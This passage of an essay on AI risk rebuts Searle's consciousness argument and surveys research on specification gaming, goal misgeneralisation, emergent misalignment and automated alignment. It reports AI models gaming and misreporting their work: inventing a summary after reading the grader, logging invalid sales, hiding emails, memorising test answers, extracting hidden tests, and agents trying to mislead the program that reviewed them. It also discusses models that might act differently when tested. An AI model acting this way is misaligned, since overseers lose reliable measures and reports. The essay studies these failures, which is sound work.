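A chess engine is a useful example because we know how it picks its moves. A simple one might look two moves ahead, at its own move and the opponent's reply. It scores each resulting position by counting 1 for a pawn, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, subtracting the value of the opponent's pieces and adding small bonuses for well-placed ones. The calculation assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the engine, so each move's value is the lowest score that any reply could produce. The engine plays the move with the highest value.

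| Engine's move | Score after one reply | Score after the other reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture a pawn with the queen | +1 | −8 | −8 |
| Advance a pawn | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Put a second rook on the c-file | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Capturing the pawn gains 1 point, but the opponent then takes the queen, leaving the engine down 8. The engine therefore advances its own pawn instead. Anyone could do this calculation with a pencil, and no step requires feeling anything about losing the queen.

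IBM's Deep Blue, which examined some 200 million positions a second, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Searle denies that it literally played chess. He says Kasparov was conscious of his opening move and of threats to his queen, while Deep Blue was conscious of nothing. Kasparov lost whether or not Searle is right about the word "play". MIRI imagines a person trapped on a giant board with a robotic knight that Deep Blue steers. That person would care which outcomes Deep Blue tends to produce and how good it is at producing them, but not whether it meets a philosopher's definition of a chess player.

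Searle could answer that the programmers wanted to win and the machine merely carried out their wishes. The Swedish mathematician Häggström gives a good reply in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, pointing out that chess programs adjust their own scoring by playing many fast games against versions of themselves. A program may come to give a high value to doubled rooks on the c-file, one of the board's eight columns, in certain pawn formations.

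In the example above, suppose self-play adds a bonus of 0.3 for two rooks on that file. The rook move is now worth 0.3, more than the pawn advance at 0.2, so the engine starts moving its rooks there. The programmers wanted the engine to win, but none of them asked it to put two rooks on that file.

Häggström calls such a tendency a "z-desire", with "z" for zombie, because it functions as a desire but involves no experience. The program makes z-choices and z-plays its z-moves, with the same result as if it were conscious. He thinks a superintelligent machine with a z-desire to make paperclips could form a z-desire to remove the people who stand in its way.

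He also argues from Searle's own admission that a program on a silicon chip might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Some people come to want terrible things and act on it, and a program that duplicated such a person's behaviour would act the same way. Searle must therefore either accept that an unconscious machine could set out to kill or withdraw his admission.

This answers Searle, because he claimed that unconscious machines could not form murderous aims of their own, but it is much less informative about how likely they are to form them. Moving rooks to the c-file is very different from wiping out humanity. A chess engine chooses only among legal moves, so it will never try to win by harming its opponent.

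### Danger without malice

In November 2014 the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered Brooks and others in an online discussion of AI. In the reply, which MIRI reprints, he says that the main concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". By quality he means the expected utility of an action, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, counting each in proportion to its probability:

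EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Here *a* is an action, *o* is an outcome, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of that outcome if the system takes the action, and U(*o*) is a number for how good the outcome is. The sign Σ means "add up over all outcomes".

For example, a delivery program might lose one point of utility for every minute a parcel takes. The motorway takes 30 minutes nine times out of ten and 80 minutes when there is a jam, so its expected utility is −(0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 80) = −35. The back roads always take 38 minutes and score −38, so the program picks the motorway. A better program would have better traffic estimates or know about more roads. Neither program would need feelings, because the expected utility formula doesn't include them.

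In the online magazine Edge, Russell describes the business of AI as maximising the expected value of whatever utility function someone supplies. That makes the choice of function very important. In his reply to Brooks, he worries that the function may not match what people value, for example because it omits something they care about.

This differs from the story Searle attacks, in which a machine becomes more like a person until it resents its masters. Bostrom had ruled out relying on that story. His definition of superintelligence is "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. In a footnote, he also declines to assume that a machine could have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about something. He believes it could, but says this seems irrelevant to the book. Searle spent much of his review refuting a premise that Bostrom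 had said he did not need, and MIRI points out that the review mentions neither passage.

Hibbard, a computer scientist, makes the same point about behaviour. Searle had written that if the inner processes of an artificial brain are wrong, the resulting behaviour is "irrelevant". Hibbard thinks this is backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. This is a little unfair to Searle, who was discussing how to build an artificial brain that does what real brains do. A replica that only looked right from outside would fail at that. But Hibbard is right that the danger depends on behaviour. He adds that computers able to run the world economy and keep everybody company would be very dangerous, and that a machine working for people's approval might change the people to get it.

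Software has already done harm without malice on a smaller scale. In 2012 faulty code in the trading programs of Knight Capital, an American financial firm, made millions of unintended trades in 45 minutes and cost the company $440 million, as MIRI recounts. The programs did not resist when people stepped in, so the case does not show that such harm could become a catastrophe.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier accepts that the mind behind the harm is unimportant, but he sees this as a reason to stop focusing on AI. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) imagines cheap 3D-printed drones that kill people at random. Terrorists, teenagers or an AI system might be making them, or even an utterly random process. People die in every case, so he thinks society should worry about the drones instead.

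But if the police shut down a workshop, a capable planner would look for another one, or for a weapon that nobody had thought to control, while a random process would not react. Lanier is right that limiting access to dangerous equipment would help against both, but the danger still depends greatly on how well the attacker chooses its next step. Russell's account is better on this point than Searle's or Lanier's.

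### Human motives

Some skeptics leave consciousness aside and say machines will lack the motives that make people dangerous. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom MIRI quotes, complains that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He says that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and that human despots are products of natural selection in one species of primate. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Russell quotes a similar remark by LeCun, who sees no reason for AI systems to have jealousy or an instinct for self-preservation unless people build these in.

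Both are right that intelligence does not bring ambition with it, but a machine could be dangerous without ambition or ill will. Builders who drain a marsh kill frogs without hating them. MIRI gives the example of invasive species, which can drive their competitors to extinction by being better at taking limited resources. Bostrom describes a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It would have a use for more computers and electricity, and Russell adds that it would have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not achieve its goal otherwise.

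Brooks later objected that this picture is incoherent, because a program smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals set by humans would have to understand the problems it was causing them. Russell answers that the machine may understand the problems perfectly well, but that they are "none of its concern". A confidence trickster, for example, needs an excellent understanding of what his victims value, and he uses that understanding to rob them.

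Understanding people could still make a machine safer, since a machine that knows what its makers meant is at least able to do it. But Brooks would need to show that the machine will act on this knowledge. A chess engine that could also perfectly predict its opponent's disappointment would play the same moves unless someone changed its scoring to count that disappointment.

### In the eye of the observer

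Searle has a deeper reply to examples like Deep Blue. He distinguishes features of the world that exist whatever anyone thinks, such as mountains, from features that depend on people's attitudes, such as money, and he puts machine computation in the second group. In his view, a person who adds 2 and 2 really is adding, while a pocket calculator only passes through electrical states that people interpret as adding. *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite* (2017) quotes the passages where he argues this and dismisses them as "a semantic quibble".

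The reply needs a fuller answer because it also applies to objectives. If a calculator is doing a sum only because an observer interprets it that way, then perhaps a machine has a goal only in that sense too, and people who fear its goals are afraid of something in their own description of the machine.

Searle grants, though, that the electrical states are "absolute or observer independent". If a chess engine controls a robot arm and everyone in the building falls asleep, the arm keeps moving the pieces. The pieces stand where they do regardless of the human-made rules that determine whether the final position counts as checkmate. If the arm were instead adding chemicals to a city's water, the people who drank it would fall ill whether or not anyone had interpreted the computer as wanting anything.

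Experiments can help show which of a machine's outcomes is its objective. Deep Blue won games, but it also used electricity and warmed the room, so a more careful skeptic might object that an observer seems to have chosen winning as the objective. If the opponent blocks one line of attack, the engine finds another that also leads towards checkmate, but it does nothing to keep the room warm if someone opens a window. Winning is therefore a better description of its objective than heating, because it lets us predict what the engine will do when circumstances change.

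The engine's past games don't fully determine which objective an observer should attribute to it. "Win" and "win against opponents who know the rules" predict the same moves in every game it has played so far, so an observer may choose the wrong one. That observer will then make false predictions when the engine plays an opponent who doesn't know the rules, which would be impossible if the objective existed only in the observer's interpretation.

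Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle had reviewed together with Bostrom's, argued in a letter to The New York Review of Books that whether something is food depends on both the stuff and the animal that eats it. It is still not a matter of opinion, since no animal can live on sand, whatever anyone believes. Floridi was writing about information, but a machine's objective likewise depends on how the machine interacts with its surroundings and is not a matter of opinion. Searle's published reply disputes Floridi's broader claims about reality but does not address the food example. Floridi agrees with Searle that digital systems cannot think, and considers them "no cleverer than a toaster", but he still regards what they are increasingly able to do as the pressing problem.

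Searle's comparison with artificial hearts does not save his argument either. He says a computer model of a brain would not produce consciousness, just as a computer model of a heart does not pump blood. An artificial heart has to duplicate the real heart's power to pump, although it need not contain muscle. Ned O'Gorman, a communication scholar writing in The Hedgehog Review (2014), asks whether an artificial heart can skip a beat in a moment of terror. If it cannot, it duplicates only one of the things a heart does.

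The ability that matters for AGI risk is choosing actions that work, and a computer can do this, not just simulate it. A simulated storm gets nobody wet, but when a program works out a route to the airport, people can follow that route and get there.

### Can a system without wants keep to an objective?

Experiments could support one part of the observer argument, which is that a system without real wants will perhaps have no stable objectives, and so will never carry through a long campaign against anybody. People's wants keep coming back, so a hungry person who gets distracted will soon remember lunch. A chatbot has no hunger to bring it back to a goal, and on request it will argue for one side of a question and then for the other.

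This is a better objection than Searle's because it is about behaviour, and it could be right about some systems. But it does not support the claim that consciousness is what matters. A thermostat can hold a room at the same temperature for years without feeling anything, and people with vivid feelings still abandon their diets. A chess engine's objective is stable because the same scoring rule runs before every move. Training does not guarantee that a large neural network will have a stable objective, and the network may end up with tendencies that conflict when circumstances change.

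Researchers can test whether a system keeps pursuing the same aim by rewording its task, putting obstacles in its way, or letting it run for longer. A model that finishes one of METR's longer software tasks has kept to one aim through many steps, whether or not it wants anything. But METR supplied that aim, so the result does not show that the model has its own objective that lasts across tasks.

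Instability would make some disasters less likely, especially those that require many copies of a system to work towards the same end for months, but it would not make a powerful system safe. Knight Capital's programs did their damage in only 45 minutes, and the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face during a test did not need a long-term goal to do it.

### Whether AI could be conscious

Researchers still disagree about whether machines could have experiences. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) reports the neuroscientist Anil Seth's warning against linking consciousness too quickly to intelligence or language just because they go together in people. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) calls machine consciousness "deeply contested" and does not try to settle the question. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) proposes asking instead about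 valence (whether a state feels good or bad), arguing that it is easier to make progress on that question.

Much of this work concerns the harm people might do to machines. A conscious AGI could suffer, so its makers could wrong it. MIRI draws an analogy with bears, where learning that they are conscious should affect how we treat them, but hikers do not need to know it to predict what a bear will do.

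Even if AI cannot be conscious, capable systems would still be dangerous. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, calls sentience "completely irrelevant" to how dangerous an AI is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues more specifically that a model may be able to tell whether its developers are testing it and behave differently when they are not, and that researchers can look for this ability without deciding whether the model feels anything. In *Searle vs Bostrom*, an online discussion, a commenter quotes the philosopher David Chalmers as saying that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not they are conscious.

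If AI can be conscious, Searle's argument is no longer reassuring. A conscious machine could have the real malice that he says computers lack, though it might equally be kind.

Consciousness could rule out AGI risk if nothing can perform as well as a person without it and no machine can have it. MIRI admits that nobody understands consciousness well enough to exclude the first possibility. But if both were true, there would be no AGI, which is the strong form of step 3. Anyone who relies on that claim needs an argument about what unconscious machines cannot do. Searle would struggle to supply one, because he allows that a chip might duplicate all of a brain's outward behaviour.

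People still confuse the question of whether a machine is conscious with the question of whether it is dangerous. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) says that advocates of AGI treat artificial consciousness as obviously imminent and therefore demand action on existential risk. That may be true of some advocates, but it is not true of Bostrom or Russell. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, found four pessimists arguing almost the reverse. They started from the idea that a superintelligent AI need not be conscious or resemble a human mind, and they feared it partly because its goals or methods might then be beyond human imagination.

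*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) claims that consciousness does matter, because AI systems that could prove they were not conscious would be safer. One reason it gives involves the "utility monster", an imaginary being that gets so much more happiness from resources than we do that maximising total happiness would mean giving it all of them. An AI that believed it was such a being might decide that killing all humans was morally right, but it could not justify this in the same way if it knew that it felt nothing.

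The subject of consciousness can affect the risk in this way, though the paper acknowledges that people could still use unconscious AI very dangerously. This doesn't support Searle's argument, because the danger comes from the imagined machine, or the people who run it, believing that it is conscious, and that belief would do as much harm if it were false.

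## How does a machine come to pursue an objective nobody intended?

Programmers can write a chess engine's objective into its scoring rule. Developers of neural networks have less direct control, because training sets the weights according to a measure of performance. This can produce an unintended objective in two ways, neither of which requires the system to feel anything. The measure may leave out something the developers care about, so that a system can score well by doing something they did not want. Or the measure may be right, but the system may learn a different objective that earns the same score in every training situation.

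### What the measure leaves out

In the reply to Brooks that MIRI reprints, Russell describes a system that controls *n* variables but has an objective that depends on only *k* of them. He says the system will often set the others to extreme values, which may be very bad if people care about one of them. He compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold, including his food.

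For example, suppose a worker has ten hours to divide between producing output and taking care, and only the output is measured. If *a* is the hours spent on output and *b* the hours spent on care, then *a* + *b* = 10. Suppose also that the true value of the work is *a* × *b*, since careless work is worthless and so is care that produces nothing.

| Output *a* (the measure) | Care *b* | True value *a* × *b* |
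|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 7 | 3 | 21 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

A worker who maximises the measure spends all ten hours on output, and the work is worth 0. The best split is five hours on output and five on care, which makes the work worth 25. The worker has nothing against care, but each hour spent on it is an hour not spent on output. Russell's word "often" matters because if care took no time, a worker could maximise output without reducing care.

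Up to five hours, the measured output and the true value rise together. A manager who saw output rise from 2 to 4 would also see the value rise from 16 to 24, and might reasonably conclude that output was a good measure. It misleads only when somebody pursues it past five hours. A measure that works well with a weak system can therefore fail with a stronger one that is better at maximizing it.

Adding care to the measure does not necessarily help. If the manager counts 2*a* + *b*, the worker still scores highest by spending all ten hours on output. If the manager counts *a* + *b*, every split scores 10, so the worker has no reason to prefer one. A crude rule works much better. If the manager requires at least three hours of care, the worker will spend seven hours on output and three on care, which is worth 21 out of a possible 25. But the manager can only make this rule after realising that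 care matters, and must be able to check that the worker follows it.

### Specification gaming

Specification gaming, or reward hacking, occurs when a system scores well on the stated measure in a way that defeats the measure's purpose. In 2016 OpenAI described a program it had trained on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets repeatedly, and never finished the race.

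Language models do similar things. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, the model had to complete several tasks, each described in its own file. One task was to summarise an article, but the file that should have contained the article was empty. The scoring program checked only that every task had an answer in roughly the right format. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program and then made up a summary of the missing article.

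In another setting, a model that was short of its sales quota could meet it by recording an invalid sale. A third setting tested whether an email assistant would hide a message recommending a better email assistant. All the leading models tested gamed the measure at least some of the time in most settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models did so least often.

The researchers also compared four openly available models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. This training raised the rate of gaming in every pair, by 32% to 170%. On average, the rate roughly quadrupled in the coding settings and rose by 43% in the others. The researchers could not tell whether the models had earned rewards for gaming during training or had learned a general style of reasoning that leads to it.

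Some of the settings may be ambiguous. In one, the model learns that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer, which could reasonably be taken as the answer the user wants. The researchers reply that at least one model had a low rate of gaming in most settings, so their intent can be understood. Companies have since replaced many of these models, so the comparison of training methods is more useful than the ranking.

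Longer programming tasks give AI agents more room to game the tests. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 tasks, from a small program for reading data files to a complete operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each required feature separately. A second, hidden set added no requirements but used the features together, as a real user would. For a database, one visible test might check that it can join two tables and another that it can group results, while a hidden test would require both at once.

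The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often did much worse on the hidden ones. With Anthropic's Claude Code, the gap was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on those with more than 25,000. One agent was supposed to write a compiler, which translates programs into instructions a computer can run. Instead, it wrote 2,900 lines of code that looked up memorised answers to the tests.

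Zhao and colleagues count the whole difference as reward hacking, which seems too broad, because an honest programmer can also write features that work separately and fail together. More capable models had smaller differences, as one would expect if some failures came from lack of skill. But the memorised compiler is plainly gaming, and even the strongest models did worse on the hidden tests.

Gaming also makes it harder to measure how capable a system is. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. On others, it submitted intermediate work containing code designed to reveal the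 hidden tests.

METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gives the model a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks and gives an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement, and adds that the wording of the tasks and the prompts may affect how often a model cheats.

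The highest figure is probably misleading, because other test results led METR to think that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. The model did some of the tasks using methods METR had forbidden, and METR could not tell how well it would have done without them.

### The coin at the end of the level

A perfect measure would prevent specification gaming, but developers could still produce a system with the wrong objective. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and nothing else earned points, so the measure was exactly what the researchers wanted.

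During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to reach it reliably, in levels that differed in every other way. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The program still avoided obstacles competently, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

In the training levels, a program that goes for the coin and a program that goes right both collect 10 points every time. Because the scores are identical, what the program learns depends on which behaviour is easier for the network to pick up, and that was apparently going right. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system learns an objective that fits the training situations but differs from the intended one in new situations. In specification gaming, a system gets a high score it does not deserve, whereas the CoinRun program got a low score because it was pursuing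 a different objective.

The program still collected the coin in many test levels, because the coin was sometimes in its way. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper, reports that a program trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline that ignored the coin got it in 55.50%. The small difference might be because the trained program was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also checked whether "go right" correctly described what the program had learned. It might instead have learned to go to the wall at the end of the level, for example. They made the wall permeable, and the program went through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. In a similar experiment, they trained a program to find a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went to the gem. If the researchers had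 wanted it to find lines of any colour, they could not have discovered the mistake from the training mazes, where every line was yellow.

When the researchers put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the program missed it far less often in the tests, and raising that share helped further. In those levels, running to the end without the coin earned nothing, so training could favour programs that went for the coin. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that when they varied the coin's position within only the last fifth of the level during training, the program learned to find it anywhere.

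This is encouraging, but the researchers knew what to vary because they had set up the problem themselves. A developer who had never thought about the coin's position would have no reason to vary it.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Training a language model on one narrow task can change its behaviour in ways that seem unrelated to that task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned, or further trained, OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the answer did not mention. After this training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

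It also began to respond to ordinary questions by saying that AI should enslave humans, giving harmful or illegal advice and praising Nazi ideology. The researchers judged 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions to be misaligned, compared with none before the extra training. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%, while weaker models were hardly affected.

The insecure code alone did not cause this. The model did not become broadly misaligned when the researchers trained it on the same code but had the user ask for insecure examples, for instance to teach a class, or when they trained it on secure code. They suggest that the difference comes from the intention the answers seem to reveal. Both "write insecure code" and "be the sort of assistant that harms people" fit the 6,000 examples, and the model seems to have learned something closer to the broader one.

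Researchers still dispute why this happens. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the competing explanations rest on different models and training data, so nobody has been able to test them against one another. The type of misbehaviour also depends on the training data. Insecure code tends to produce models that seek control or violate privacy, while incorrect advice produces models that make harmful recommendations. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect varied across questions. They tried different training schedules to get a model that learned the narrow task but behaved better elsewhere, with little success.

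These experiments show that developers can change a model in ways they neither intended nor expected, even when training produces exactly the behaviour they wanted on the task itself. But the models do not clearly have an unintended objective. Betley and colleagues call the misbehaviour diffuse and not directed at a goal. A model that praises Nazis in one answer and recommends something dangerous in the next need not be pursuing any goal.

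A system that learns to game the measure it is trained on can also begin to misbehave elsewhere. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained an openly available model on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. They told the model about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. Once the model had learned to cheat, it behaved worse in unrelated scenarios. In one, it works for a trading firm that will expand the model's role if one more human manager is found to have broken the rules, and the model could fabricate the evidence. Misbehavior in these scenarios did not increase in training runs where the model never learned to cheat.

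### Squirrels and sugar

Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce this sort of mismatch. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare training with natural selection. Squirrels that hid nuts were more likely to survive the winter, so squirrels evolved an urge to hide nuts. They did not need to understand winter or want descendants.

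Human appetites developed in much the same way. Sweet food was usually nutritious when our ancestors evolved, and a taste for sugar was easier to evolve than an understanding of nutrition. Now that people can make sweets, the same taste leads them to eat unhealthy food. Yudkowsky and Soares describe human desires as "brittle proxies" for what evolution selected, which match it less closely as people gain intelligence and technology.

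They think chatbot flattery is an early example in AI. If people reward a model for answers they like, the training data fit both the goal "help the user" and the goal "get the user's approval". A model that has learned to seek approval may keep flattering someone who is losing touch with reality. This combines both kinds of mistake, because approval was an imperfect measure of help.

Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build AGI and once worked with Yudkowsky, objects in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* to the argument that a mind picked at random would almost certainly not care about humans. He says developers will start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some people, rather than pick minds at random. He adds that training already has a real influence on language models, and that more intelligent animals tend to be more compassionate.

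The point about random minds is a good reply to some arguments for AGI risk, but it does not answer the comparison with evolution. Squirrels are not random either. Natural selection shaped their behaviour over millions of years, yet it gave them an urge to hide nuts rather than a wish to have descendants. Goertzel is right that training influences language models, but the training on insecure code influenced GPT-4o in a way nobody had chosen. Compassion in mammals evolved alongside care for their young. A machine with a different history might not share it, though one that learns from human writing might acquire some.

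The comparison has a weakness that Goertzel does not mention. Evolution could not foresee that sugar would become a problem, but developers can look for such problems before they release a system, and they can retrain it, as the CoinRun researchers did. Human behavior also still serves survival and reproduction better than the comparison may suggest. Most people still like food that keeps them alive, and there are more than eight billion of them. Evolution shows that selecting for one thing can produce creatures that pursue another. It does not show how often training will do this or how bad the results will be, so it cannot support the authors' prediction that a superintelligent AI probably won't aim at anything good.

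### Are these just bugs?

A programmer might say that these are familiar bugs of the kind engineers fix. On this view, someone left care out of the measure or put every coin in the same place, and the program's behavior inevitably followed from that mistake.

The mistake can fairly be called a bug, but its consequences can differ from those of an ordinary one. A program with a bug often crashes or produces nonsense, whereas the CoinRun program kept all its skill and used it to go to the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues propose distinguishing these failures by comparing how probable a program's path would be if the program were heading for some goal with how probable the same path would be if the program were just following fixed responses. They tried this on paths they had generated in a small grid. When a path led efficiently to the goal's former location, their method gave a 99.99%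 probability that the program was goal-directed. When the program got stuck after starting from a new place, the probability was about 7%.

A program that gets stuck does little damage, but one that competently pursues the wrong objective can do more damage as it becomes more capable. An engineer also can't fix it by correcting a faulty line of code, because the mistake lies in the training and its effects are spread through the weights.

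Some also object, correctly, that today's models mostly do what people ask. Before the extra training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the questions that Betley and colleagues used. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues designed their settings to tempt models, so the rates they found are weak evidence of how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use.

But the CoinRun program also did what its makers wanted as long as the coin was on the right. Anyone who had watched it only in such levels would have called it reliable. Good behaviour in familiar situations is therefore weak evidence of what a system will do in very different ones. Still, language models learn from far more varied situations than the CoinRun program did, and more variety in training fixed that program's behaviour. Their good record is some evidence that they will keep behaving well, especially in situations similar to those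 in which people already use them.

### How well do the remedies work?

Better instructions and better measures reduce specification gaming. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues allowed models to skip a task they could not do, gaming in the empty-file setting fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, where it fell to 7%. Telling models not to record invalid sales brought that kind of gaming close to zero. Neither remedy worked as well when a programming problem included an incorrect test. The researchers also note that their instructions named the exact trick to prevent, but in real use nobody can list every trick in advance.

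Jose and Stastny prevented the wider misbehaviour by fixing the weaknesses in their programming tests, so that the model could not learn to cheat. They also tried telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable in this case. The model then cheated on the tests but behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never learned to cheat, presumably because cheating with permission does not suggest bad intentions. They mention that another group found no measurable benefit from this method in the models it tested, so it may not work for every model.

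A third attempt made the misbehaviour worse. Before the model learned to cheat, Jose and Stastny trained it on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model seemed to accept this view and maintained it when they argued against it. But after learning to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on their scale of misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. Questioning the model about its views alone would have wrongly suggested that the remedy had worked.

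Researchers have also tried to repair models after training. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, a 2026 paper, describes a model that gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after training on risky financial advice. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity towards honesty while it was answering. Two versions of this method reduced the rate to 24.2% and 20.8%, but the rate before the financial training was zero.

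Removing bad examples from the training data may not be enough either. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model produced sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned, although a reader would have seen nothing suspicious in the numbers.

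The most encouraging evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which covers ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each one, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small language model. For up to 48 hours, the agents read earlier research, proposed methods, tried each one in about half an hour of training and shared the results.

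Chen and colleagues took care over the measure. For each test, they calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 60% to 80% would score 0.5. They combined several tests by taking the geometric mean, which for two tests is the square root of their product. A method that scored 1 on one test and 0 on another would have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0, so agents could not succeed by neglecting a test. The geometric mean would also have fixed the ten-hours example, because the square root of *a* × *b* is greatest when both are 5.

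For all ten problems, the best method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly persisted when another AI system probed the models in longer conversations. But when the agents worked towards only one test, the improvement did not generalise, as we would expect if the argument about incomplete measures is right.

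The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the problems, giving them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Using about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score for good behaviour to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training. The score covers only the ten problems in the study.

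Chen and colleagues found that some of the automated researchers cheated on the measure used to score them. This happened in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but eight tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. None of the cheating affected the methods that Chen and colleagues reported. They warn that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and that other agents might try harder.

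So developers can greatly reduce misbehaviour that they know how to measure. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not apply to problems that are rare, new or hard to judge. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), argue that AI systems doing safety research on such problems could make systematic mistakes that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then be wrongly confident that a system was safe. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that existing remedies can create similar false confidence, because the misbehaviour can remain hidden until a particular context triggers it.

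METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. It reasoned that if OpenAI could catch the model cheating and concealing things, the company would probably have caught worse tendencies too. But METR said it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

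## Why does it matter that the builders cannot read what a system has learned?

If developers could read a model's objective from its weights, they would have less reason to fear that it was hiding misbehaviour. They can record every number inside the model while it answers a question, change any of them and run it again, which is far more than neuroscientists can do with a living brain. But they can do all this without knowing what those billions of numbers do together.

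### A chip with nothing hidden

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how much a scientist can learn from complete access to a system that engineers already understand. They chose the MOS 6502, a simple processor used in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's games console. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or tiny switches, are connected. Their reconstruction was accurate enough to run the original games in simulation. Jonas and Kording treated Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three behaviours of an animal, and studied the chip with standard neuroscience methods.

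Neuroscientists learn a lot from brain damage, so Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still started. All three games needed 1,560 of the transistors, and only one game needed another 186. The transistors that only Donkey Kong needed are not specialised for that game. Each belongs to some simple circuit, such as one that adds two digits, which Donkey Kong happened to need when the other games did not. Someone studying a brain in this way might mistake such parts for Donkey Kong cells.

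The other methods also found patterns, but these were either misleading or not very informative.

| What they did | What they found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the last dot on the screen | Some transistors respond strongly to brightness | The five examples have no direct role in setting it |
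| Averaged activity over whole regions | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Checked whether activity in one region helps to predict activity in another | In Pitfall, the part that holds results has no influence on the chip's other small stores | It does influence them |
| Summarised all the activity as six patterns | Some patterns match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | Both signals are real but explain little about how the chip processes information |

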